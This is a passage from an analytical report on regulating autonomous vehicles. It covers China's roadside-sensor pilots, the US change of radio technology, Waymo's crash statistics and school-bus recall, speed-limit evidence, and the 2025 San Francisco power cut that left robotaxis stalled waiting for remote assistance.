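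The second function advises the car on its speed as it approaches a signal. If the light 120 metres ahead will turn green in 8 seconds, the car can arrive on time at 54 km/h instead of hurrying and then stopping. This is much easier than locating a cyclist, because the signal controller already knows when the light will change and an error of half a metre is harmless. A driver or camera can still see the light, too. The 50 percent gain is plausible for a test car on a route with many signals, but it would probably shrink if a queue of other vehicles limited the car's speed.

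Companies make similar claims about private trials. The carmaker Dongfeng says that in the city of Shiyan, cooperation between vehicles and roadside systems improves operating efficiency by more than 20 percent compared with vehicles working alone, according to Gasgoo's *Dongfeng's Liu Zhifeng* (2026). Only 15 of the roughly 245 vehicles there are driverless, so any gain must come mostly from helping human drivers.

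### Running costs and paused projects

Sensors need cleaning, calibration, electricity and repair for as long as vehicles rely on them. Wu told 拾元 that a medium-sized pilot project costs tens of millions of yuan a year to run, mostly at public expense, and that carmakers are reluctant to subscribe. An average pilot city serves about 5,000 vehicles. If its system cost 30 million yuan a year and only those vehicles paid, each would pay 6,000 yuan a year (about $840), which is a lot for a service that works only at some junctions. The cost is easier to justify if the same equipment improves traffic signals for everyone, but then the city should pay for it from its traffic budget.

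Some cities have slowed or paused their projects. Yang blames officials who expected a quick commercial return from what he considers public infrastructure. Liu Jinjing, a director of a Shenzhen operator, blames a lack of understanding more than a lack of money, and describes cities that built without a clear purpose and left equipment idle. Liu Jianquan, who runs a Shanghai company in the field, says some cities bought expensive, high-specification equipment that did not suit local needs. All three sell or run such systems, so their criticism is more persuasive than their success figures.

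Other cities have looked for income elsewhere. Deqing, a county in Zhejiang, has gathered more than 7,000 terabytes of data and sold a data product on an exchange. But a buyer in another city may find such data hard to use, because local systems can differ. Nanjing's three-year plan for vehicle-road-cloud integration describes districts developing their own projects, such as red-light warnings in one and a driverless bus loop in another. Critics raised this problem early on. In June 2024 the newspaper 中国证券报 (2024) quoted a technology chief at the roadside-systems company Mogo, who complained of fragmented equipment with no common design.

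The same newspaper reported that an official Beijing company expected to cover 600 square kilometres by the end of July 2024 and 3,000 within the next two years. In November 2026 Xinhua still gave the size of the zone as 600 square kilometres. Expansion is well behind that schedule but has not stopped, since Beijing was seeking a contractor in October to supervise work in two central districts.

### Data that cannot yet control a car

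Yao Danya, a professor at Tsinghua University, told 拾元 that roadside data are not yet accurate, reliable or stable enough to control vehicles directly. Weather and poor installation make data quality fluctuate, so a system that meets the half-metre and 99 percent requirements at inspection may later fall short. Messages relayed through the mobile network can also arrive too late when many vehicles request data at once.

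Professor Yao works on these systems and wants them to succeed, and so has less to gain from a harsh verdict than from a favorable one. The industry's timetable also supports a harsh verdict. Li expected production cars to receive the new functions through apps and dashboard screens in 2026, but not to connect them to driving systems until 2027. By October, 22 carmakers had joined the effort and 21 models were in joint testing.

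Officials are more optimistic about some uses. In January, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported a draft standard for grading roadside equipment across the 20 cities and listed ten functions as ready for wide use, including signal information and cooperative emergency braking. Signal information is probably ready, but the case for cooperative braking is weaker unless the car treats the message as one input among several.

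Liu Jinjing called 2026 the year of the "big exam" for the first pilot cities, when the government would review them. As of early December, no results appear to be public. In late October a ministry official was still promising to advance the pilots. Device totals don't show whether the equipment works or reduces crashes, so a useful published review would include the number of false and missed warnings at each junction, the share of time that equipment was out of order, and crash rates before and after installation.

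### Why carmakers hold back

Only 344,000 new passenger cars, or 4.03 percent of those delivered in China in the first half of 2026, had the radio needed to receive roadside messages, according to *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026). The radio, called C-V2X (cellular vehicle-to-everything), can send messages directly between devices without using a mobile mast. At that rate, equipping 30 percent of a city's junctions would help in about 1.2 percent of crossings by new cars, and in a smaller share of crossings by older cars, which make up most of the traffic.

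National standards for the radio are voluntary, and carmakers believe a large screen sells more cars. An executive at a company that supplies the radios told 范 that they had become very cheap. If so, carmakers are reluctant to install them less because of the price than because there is nothing useful to receive.

The government can end the waiting by making the radio compulsory. In July 2026, the transport ministry issued for comment a draft standard that would require it in all new commercial coaches and lorries 25 months after the standard takes effect. An anonymous industry source told 范 that officials have also begun work on a mandatory standard for vehicles more generally. China's new-car safety rating will add pressure from 2027, with three new tests that use the radio and stricter versions of three existing ones. India plans to go further by requiring C-V2X in every new motor vehicle,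 including motorcycles, from October 2028.

TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) forecasts that about 25 percent of vehicles in China will have C-V2X radios by 2030, depending on government mandates. Mandates would solve the coverage problem but would not improve the roadside data, so China could have millions of receivers before it has warnings that a driving system should act on.

### The American change of radio

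Decades ago, the United States reserved 75 megahertz of radio spectrum, from 5.850 to 5.925 gigahertz, for road safety. Road agencies first used it for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. The Federal Communications Commission, which manages the spectrum, called DSRC deployment over two decades "extremely sparse" in its *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025).

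In November 2020 the FCC opened the lower 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, and kept the upper 30 for transport. It also chose C-V2X as the only technology for the remaining band, so existing DSRC transmitters would have to be replaced or switched off. A car with a DSRC radio cannot receive C-V2X messages. Transport groups challenged the order in court and lost. The FCC settled the technical rules in November 2024, and DSRC operations must end on 14 December 2026.

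Few agencies had much equipment to switch off. The notice lists 124 active licensees, and 82 of them had not confirmed by the 2022 deadline that they had left the lower part of the band. The commission thought many of these 82 either had no equipment there or had neglected the paperwork, so it gave them more time. Another 28 licensees had received permission to use C-V2X before the final rules.

The commission considers 30 megahertz enough for basic safety services, according to Hogan Lovells' *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*. Short warnings need little capacity, but continuously describing every road user at a busy junction needs much more, so the smaller band may limit the most ambitious uses. ITS America, which represents the intelligent-transport industry, welcomed the rules in *FCC Releases Second 5.9GHZ Report and Order* (2024) because agencies no longer had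 to depend on temporary waivers.

Progress since then has varied by state. Utah had upgraded about 60 percent of its junctions by August 2025, while progress in other states has been far less visible. Federal grants for roadside equipment and tests total just over $70 million, which is small for a country of this size. The long dispute over spectrum also gave carmakers no reason to choose a radio that might soon be obsolete. A car bought today may be on the road for 15 years, and neither country has kept a stable plan for connecting cars for that long.

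In the survey by Italiano and colleagues, American experts placed more value on basic warnings, while European experts gave more weight to live maps and advanced cooperation between vehicles and roads. The survey was small, so this is at most a hint that the two groups want different things from the technology.

### How far a vehicle can go alone

According to Securities Times (2026), Li argues that no vehicle can achieve high-level automation alone and that networked cooperation is inevitable. Liu Zhifeng, a senior engineer at Dongfeng, thinks the intelligence of individual vehicles is approaching its limit in rare situations. Both men work on connected systems. Their best argument is that a camera cannot see through a van, a physical limit that software cannot remove.

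However, Waymo's cars already carry passengers through thousands of junctions that send them no messages, so such messages are not necessary. Li himself told the same conference that vehicle-road-cloud integration is not opposed to vehicle intelligence but is the next step in its development. That position is easier to defend, and it implies that vehicle intelligence comes first.

A vehicle can also compensate for what it cannot see by slowing down, as careful human drivers do at blind corners. At 30 km/h, with the same braking as before and a third of a second of delay, a car stops in less than 9 metres. Driving a 50-metre stretch at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes about 2.4 seconds longer. These delays add up on a street with many parked vans, and a reliable roadside sensor could signal to the car when slowing down is worthwhile.

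A car that speeds up because it has received no warning depends on the roadside sensor being switched on, clean and correctly aimed. The lack of a warning may mean that the side street is empty or that the equipment has failed. A power cut could disable the transmitter and the traffic signal together, just when the car needs more help. Attackers can jam a radio even if they can't forge the signature on its messages. A car sold in Wuxi may also be driven in a town that has no roadside equipment.

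For these reasons, a driving system should let messages make it more cautious but never less cautious. Missing or late data would then leave the car no worse off than it is today, and a city could install sensors at its worst junctions without equipping the rest. Signal timing can be an exception, because the car still checks the light before it crosses. The drawback of this rule is that roadside sensors cannot deliver much of the promised gain in speed and can only improve safety where people are hard to see.

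A new national project could measure that gain. According to Hunan Daily (2026), it began in Changsha on 30 November 2026 and aims to test cooperation on about 10,000 vehicles with driver assistance, 1,000 automated vehicles and 100 vehicles in motorway convoys. The tests are meant to cover more than 55.5 million kilometres. If the organisers switched off the messages in a random half of the cars, they could compare the two halves on the same streets. Hard braking and near misses would be frequent enough to give a clear answer, though serious crashes might still be too rare.

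## What vehicle regulation covers and what the crash record shows

Most robotaxis operate without roadside messages, so a government might leave the streets alone and focus on how well the vehicles drive. Vehicle-centred regulation involves testing, approving, investigating or recalling the vehicle and its driving system. Every large car market already has some version of it, though countries disagree about how much a company must prove before its cars reach the road.

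### Self-certification in the United States

American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal standards, so they can sell a new model without the government's approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks some vehicles afterwards. The standards cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A company that puts its driving system into an ordinary car that meets these standards needs only whatever permission the state requires.

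A vehicle without pedals or a steering wheel faces more obstacles, because some standards are written for vehicles with human drivers. Its maker can apply for an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Ahsan and colleagues consider exemptions unsuitable for large commercial services.

Federal oversight of the driving itself begins after deployment. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. The agency uses these reports to look for defects. If a vehicle has one, the company must recall it, which for a robotaxi usually means sending new software to the whole fleet. This process led Waymo to recall thousands of vehicles and suspend freeway trips in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps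 in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so the public cannot calculate crash rates for most American operators or compare them with human drivers. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### Approval before sale and the safety case

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it, and this type approval is valid in every member state. For an ordinary car, the authority relies mainly on set tests, such as measuring stopping distance. No list of tests could cover everything an automated vehicle might meet, so the EU's 2022 rules for automated driving also require the manufacturer to explain how it identified the hazards, how the system deals with them, and how it will monitor the vehicles in use. These rules initially limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year.

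Regulators increasingly ask for this explanation as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. The main claim might be that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk on certain city streets. Narrower claims support it, such as that the car stops for pedestrians at unlit crossings. The evidence for these claims comes from simulations, track tests and driving records. Waymo sets acceptance criteria for different kinds of hazard and assesses each new version of its system against them before release. But the company writes the argument itself, and a reviewer could check the evidence for every claim and still miss a hazard that nobody had thought to include.

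The new United Nations regulation on automated driving also relies on a safety case, physical tests, monitoring in service and an audit of how the company manages safety. It has two versions because countries approve vehicles differently. One is for countries that recognise each other's approvals, including most of Europe, and the other is a global technical regulation for countries such as the United States and China to write into their own law. Ahsan and colleagues find that rules outside the United States are converging on this approach, but think the country could copy them only in part.

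China is turning recommended standards into compulsory ones. In July 2026, Economic Information Daily reported that the industry ministry had been issuing mandatory national standards for driver assistance and automated driving. The ministry's Guo Shougang also promised to continue the vehicle-road-cloud pilots, so China is both regulating the vehicle and changing its surroundings.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. A passenger service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the authorities that license taxis in its area, which in London means Transport for London. These authorities can raise matters that no vehicle test covers, such as where the cars will wait between trips. Ministers must also consult emergency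 services and traffic authorities before they grant a permit. Waymo's planned London service may soon provide evidence of how well this local oversight works.

### American plans for testing how a vehicle drives

The Trump administration wants to remove rules written for human drivers and add some written for machines. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the requirements for how well they stop. This would help Tesla, whose Cybercab is meant to have no manual controls. The agency may also drop the requirement for mirrors.

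The national strategy followed on 3 September. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* lists four objectives: safety, regulatory certainty, innovation and "interoperable corridors" across state lines. The safety objective includes the country's first safety standards for automated vehicle competency. Only the corridors objective seems likely to involve the road.

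Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Bloomberg that the agency would start by asking the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a vehicle should have and how to test them. Morrison wants objective tests so that manufacturers can be certain whether their vehicles comply. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Waymo plans to have several times its current number of cars by then.

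A trial at the University of Michigan shows how such tests would keep a very unsafe system off the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source Level 4 driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It showed 6 of the 14 competencies they tested for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

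It is less certain that fixed tests could distinguish a good system from a very good one, since developers can tune their software to a published list of scenarios. Liu and colleagues also found dangerous situations they had not known about, which suggests that regulators should vary the scenarios. But more variation would make manufacturers less certain of passing, so Morrison may have to give up some of that certainty.

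### Waymo's crash rate

The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 federal reports from 2021 to 2024. Many were duplicates, and some described events on private land, manual driving or incidents too minor to count as crashes, such as a parking-gate arm hitting a car. Excluding these left 736 crashes across all companies.

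Most of these crashes were too minor to compare with police records of human crashes. The researchers read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. Only 22 percent met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on the same kinds of road in the same urban areas and years.

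Waymo's own analysis, on its Safety Impact page, covers far more driving. It compares crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) also summarises a study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo.

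| Study | Miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes worth reporting to police | 68% (95% interval: 60–75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes with non-fatal injuries | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes in which any airbag inflated | 82% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
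| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Claims for property damage | 88% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% |

The 95 percent figure is based on about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because there were so few crashes, the range allowing for chance is roughly 85 to 99 percent. Swiss Re also compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars, many of which have automatic braking, and found only slightly smaller reductions of 86 and 90 percent.

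In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions are down by 96 percent and those involving pedestrians by 93 percent, but rear-end crashes are down by only 48 percent. Other drivers still run into Waymo's cars, which rarely run into other vehicles themselves.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found a similar pattern across all American operators by comparing the mix of crash types, a method that doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across oncoming traffic made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. However, most of the sample is Waymo's, and the companies write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort those descriptions, but it often missed cases in which the automated car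 had struck another vehicle, so the rear-end result is based on the coded fields in the reports.

### How far the percentages depend on the comparison

Waymo and IIHS find almost the same reduction in injury crashes, but they use very different human benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use a rate of 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Waymo uses 3.77. In San Francisco, the rates are 1.27 and 6.71.

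Waymo adjusts the police figures in two ways. It assumes that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68. It also weights each part of a city by how much its own cars drive there:

H = Σ sᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the human crash rate in area i and sᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that area. If humans have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and Waymo drives 80 percent of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. This is fairer than a simple average because downtown streets are harder to drive on. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas and did not correct for unreported injuries, but they also left out Waymo crashes that seemed too minor to report.

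Waymo's own count of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which includes minor and alleged injuries, is 55 percent below the lower human rate from IIHS. This comparison is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo. The size of Waymo's advantage depends on the benchmark, but no reasonable benchmark eliminates it.

Results for single cities are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, a gap that Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent crash reporting. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, based on only two crashes. The IIHS sample included only three Waymo crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers. Waymo's larger dataset shows an 86 percent reduction in crashes that injure cyclists.

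Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody aboard, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang found that the empty cars account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often crashes of driverless and human-driven cars cause an injury. Waymo responds that it counts anyone hurt, including people outside its cars, and that airbags inflate even in an empty car. Since crashes that inflated an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone, empty cars probably explain only a small part of Waymo's overall advantage.

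These results cover only Waymo's driving on mapped city streets where it rarely snows, and they exclude freeways. They don't show that Tesla, Zoox or any Chinese operator is as safe, or that Waymo will do as well in a Denver winter.

### Too few miles for a conclusion about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce

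50 × 0.022 = 1.1 fatal crashes.

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a probability of e^−1.1, or about 33 percent, of recording no deaths.

More miles make a real difference easier to detect, but each fatal crash raises the number required. A fleet with one fatal crash would need about 250 million miles before the whole 95 percent interval fell below the human rate, and a fleet with two would need about 330 million. These figures are probably too low, because the human rate includes fast roads outside Waymo's service areas, where crashes are deadlier.

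Waymo therefore doesn't publish a separate result for deaths. It groups them with serious injuries, where its record is very good, and points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. A company's own simulation is weak evidence, but the drop in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely. Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so there may be enough data within a year or two to determine whether deaths are also lower.

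### The case for regulating only the vehicle

These results make a strong case for vehicle-centred regulation. Waymo's cars cause far fewer injuries without any changes to the streets. A software update can reach every car in a fleet within days, while a city may need decades to redesign its junctions. The company pays for the improvement, and towns that cannot afford better streets also benefit.

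Vehicle regulation also gives officials a definite standard to enforce. They can check a car's behaviour against it, order a recall and keep the fleet off roads it cannot handle. Redesigning the mobility system means waiting for many public bodies to agree on speeds, kerbs and budgets while human drivers continue to kill people. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human* that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human record.

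This case depends on regulators noticing when a system gets worse. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but said in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of accounts by hand, which will not be possible with a fleet five times as large. Mandatory mileage reports and a single record for each crash would solve much of this problem, and neither requires changing the streets.

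### School buses and a recall that did not end the problem

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped bus. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove past while the signals were still on. Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre (2026), *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

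Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). Waymo had received no reports of collisions.

Violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says most of them occurred after the update, but does not give the total. Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citations since March.

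Both statements can be true, because the later violations may have happened mostly during the winter, or police may have missed some. The fact that most violations came after the update also doesn't prove that it had no effect, because Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with about 171 million in all the years before, so its cars must have met many more buses. Calculating a violation rate would require the number of encounters, which nobody has published. The update clearly did not solve the problem, though, and almost a year passed before the agency formally asked why.

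Counts by American bus drivers suggest that human drivers also pass school buses illegally, tens of millions of times in a school year. But a software fault, unlike one driver's bad habit, affects every car that runs the same version. Regulators therefore have good reason to take a few dozen violations by one fleet more seriously than the same number by unrelated drivers.

Local bodies could have reduced the danger. A school district can plan its routes so that fewer children have to cross the road, and share its timetable so that robotaxis avoid streets where buses are loading. It could also fit buses with a device that reports their position and whether the stop arm is out. This would be consistent with the rule that a message should only make a car more cautious. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading, but Waymo declined.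 The city could not require Waymo to comply, because Texas bars local governments from regulating driverless vehicles.

None of these measures would have excused the cars' failure to obey a bus's flashing lights, which every driver must do by law, and that failure should be fixed in the software. But the episode shows a limit of relying on recalls alone, because children remained exposed while the company revised its system and the agency assessed the result. A temporary ban during school hours would have protected them immediately and required no rebuilding.

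### The Safe System approach

Critics of vehicle-centred regulation often draw on the Safe System approach, which grew out of Sweden's Vision Zero policy of 1997 and similar Dutch work. It assumes that people will make mistakes and that their bodies can survive only a limited impact, so those who set speeds, design streets and build vehicles share responsibility with road users for preventing deaths. Streetsblog USA, which campaigns against dependence on cars, wrote that "safer than humans" was better than nothing but "still an unlivable standard".

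Speed shows why even a very good driving system needs help from its surroundings. A robotaxi that can stop in less than 9 metres at 30 km/h will not hit a child who steps out 12 metres ahead. At 50 km/h, with the same delay of a third of a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, it covers 4.6 metres before it starts to brake, and has 7.4 metres left. Its speed at impact is

v = √(13.9² − 2 × 6 × 7.4) ≈ 10.2 metres per second,

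or about 37 km/h. Better software could shorten the delay or slow the car earlier if it expected the child, but it cannot change how far a car travels while braking. The city sets the speed limit.

There is good evidence that slower streets save lives. In 2024, George Yannis and Eva Michelaraki reviewed 40 European cities that had introduced 30 km/h limits and found that deaths had fallen by 37 percent on average. Street design can be just as effective. An IIHS study of 23 American junctions converted to roundabouts found that injury crashes had fallen by about 80 percent.

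These figures probably overstate what a typical city would gain. Authorities often choose dangerous junctions to improve, and a very bad year is usually followed by a better one anyway. Cities that lower their limits may also add cameras or cycle lanes. Signs alone achieve less. A 2018 study for the British government found that 20 mph limits without physical changes lowered typical speeds by less than 1 mph, with no clear effect on crashes in most areas.

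### What robotaxis can achieve at a realistic share of traffic

A lower speed limit applies to every vehicle on the street, but a robotaxi's better driving helps only in situations that involve the robotaxi. Let p be the share of all driving that autonomous vehicles do, r the reduction in their crash rate, and n the average number of vehicles in a crash. While p is small, the total number of crashes falls by about

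p × r × n.

The factor n appears because when an autonomous vehicle avoids a collision, the other vehicle avoids it too. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, according to figures that Waymo cites. If r is 0.8 and autonomous vehicles do 1 percent of the driving, injury crashes fall by 0.01 × 0.8 × 1.8, or 1.4 percent.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h limits, average of 40 European cities | 37% fewer deaths |
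| Roundabouts at 23 American junctions | About 80% fewer injury crashes at those junctions |
| Autonomous vehicles do 1% of driving | About 1.4% fewer injury crashes |
| Autonomous vehicles do 10% of driving | About 14% fewer injury crashes |

Robotaxis are far from doing even 1 percent of American driving. At its pace in the second quarter of 2026, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, or around 0.006 percent of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive. Goldman Sachs projects a million robotaxis worldwide by 2030. If all of them worked in the United States and each drove 60,000 miles a year, they would do just under 2 percent of the country's driving, and injury crashes would fall by less than 3 percent. If deaths fell in proportion, that would save about 1,000 lives a year, a large benefit from one technology, but most road deaths would still occur.

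Robotaxis could reduce deaths much more in a city where they are common. They would have to do between a quarter and a third of the city's driving to match a 37 percent reduction in deaths, assuming they prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent injuries.

For the next several years, a city that wants fewer deaths has more to gain from slower and better-designed streets than from robotaxis. This is an argument for doing both. Waymo describes its cars as one part of a Safe System because they obey the speed limit and passengers must wear seat belts. It adds that private investment in robotaxis does not stop governments from making roads safer. That is true financially, but a city council might still cite the promise of driverless cars to postpone an unpopular speed limit. Lower limits also make robotaxis safer, and on a street with one lane each way, a car that obeys the limit slows everyone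 behind it.

### What a crash rate leaves out

A crash rate counts only collisions, so it leaves out a robotaxi that blocks a traffic lane for 20 minutes unless another car hits it. It leaves out the school-bus violations for the same reason. Alongside the good crash figures, Smart Cities Dive also mentions robotaxis driving into flooded streets and getting in the way of emergency vehicles.

Someone can die because an ambulance was delayed, even if there was no collision. In July 2026 Morrison called on companies to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, who are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off". Morrison also arranged to meet developers about the problem.

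Rates per mile also don't reflect how many miles the cars drive. Because their injury rate is 82 percent lower, robotaxis reduce the total number of injury crashes as long as more than 18 percent of their miles replace human driving. But the additional miles still take up road space and can slow buses, so a city could end up with fewer injuries and worse traffic. To find out, it would need to record minutes of delay as carefully as NHTSA records crashes.

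## When many vehicles stop at once

A robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane delays the people behind it, but several hundred that stop on the same evening can keep ambulances out of a district. Testing cars one at a time cannot reveal this risk, because the risk comes from what the cars share.

### Why safe cars can fail together

Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each is stuck 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others. On average, one car is stuck at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stuck at once is about one in nine million. A company with cars this reliable might conclude that it needs only a few recovery crews.

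That conclusion fails if one event can affect every car. The cars in a fleet usually run the same software, so if one hesitates at a dark traffic signal, the others probably will too. They also depend on the same mobile networks and send requests for help to the same remote staff. Human drivers get confused in a power cut too, but they react in different ways and don't have to wait for an answer from a control room. The mass stoppage of Baidu's cars in Wuhan showed that the problem is not limited to Waymo.

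The cars can also obstruct one another. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, describes robotaxis travelling in a long line. If the first one doesn't know what to do, he said, "the rest turn into paperweights".

When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue its trip, it has to reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard that every such stop must meet. Smith thinks a car should arguably count as Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote assistance in a way that a human driver would not.

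A new label would not clear a blocked junction, but regulators could test vehicles against a minimum standard. When one car's system cannot handle a situation, stopping on the spot may be the cautious option, because a stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone. If 400 cars do the same, the danger shifts to people elsewhere, who wait longer for a fire engine.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco, or about 130,000 customers. Traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

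Waymo's driving system treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then goes in turn. It may also ask remote staff to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived close together that a backlog formed. Some cars stood at junctions with their hazard lights on while they waited for an answer.

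San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. That number is hard to reconcile with a fleet of about 1,000. The authority may have counted stops instead of cars, since one car can stall at several junctions, or it may have used a larger figure for the fleet.

The consequences for emergency services are clearer. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered them. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and police or fire crews handled at least two of those retrievals.

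San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads immediately. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon. The gridlock also had other causes. Police had to direct traffic at major junctions, and the city's light rail and the regional BART trains cut service. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the delay came from the stalled cars.

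Waymo's main remedy was a software update that alerts every car to a regional power cut, so that it can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. These changes address the cause Waymo identified, but they also let the cars do more without a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, which Waymo has not disclosed.

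### What remains conjecture

Smith offered several explanations as speculation, including that the power cut had also disabled wireless communications and left the cars unable to receive help. Axios reported that the outage did affect mobile networks, and other experts suspected the same cause. Waymo blamed a surge in requests and slow responses, so at least some requests must have reached its staff, though other cars may still have lost their connection.

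Another possibility is that the staff gave advice but the cars rejected it as unsafe. Waymo's cars can reject advice in normal operation, but no public evidence shows that they did so that night.

Smith also suspected that the queue was poorly managed. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may help a car that is boxed in while the car blocking it waits for an hour. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March 2026, Waymo said it was creating a triage system to prioritise problems, which suggests that its earlier method was inadequate. This evidence makes the third conjecture the best supported, but it does not show how much delay poor ordering caused.

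Waymo apologised at the hearing and confirmed that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. City officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff the company had per vehicle, or when it would have more capacity. Waymo had published national staffing figures only weeks earlier, so they may have been declining to give figures for San Francisco or for the night of the outage.

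### How a queue traps a fleet

Remote assistance can quickly become a bottleneck. In an invented example, a city has 500 robotaxis, and during a power cut each one requests help after 10 minutes of driving and stays where it is until someone answers. Twenty assistants, each taking 2 minutes per request, can clear 10 requests a minute.

At first all 500 cars are moving and they send about 50 requests a minute. The number of stopped cars therefore grows by about 40 a minute. As more cars stop, fewer are left to send new requests. If D is the number still driving, the queue stops growing when

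D / 10 = 10,

which gives D = 100. The other 400 cars are standing still. Because 10 of them get an answer each minute, each stop lasts 400 / 10 = 40 minutes. A car then drives for 10 minutes and stops for another 40.

The number of cars still driving after t minutes is roughly

D(t) = 100 + 400e^(−t/10).

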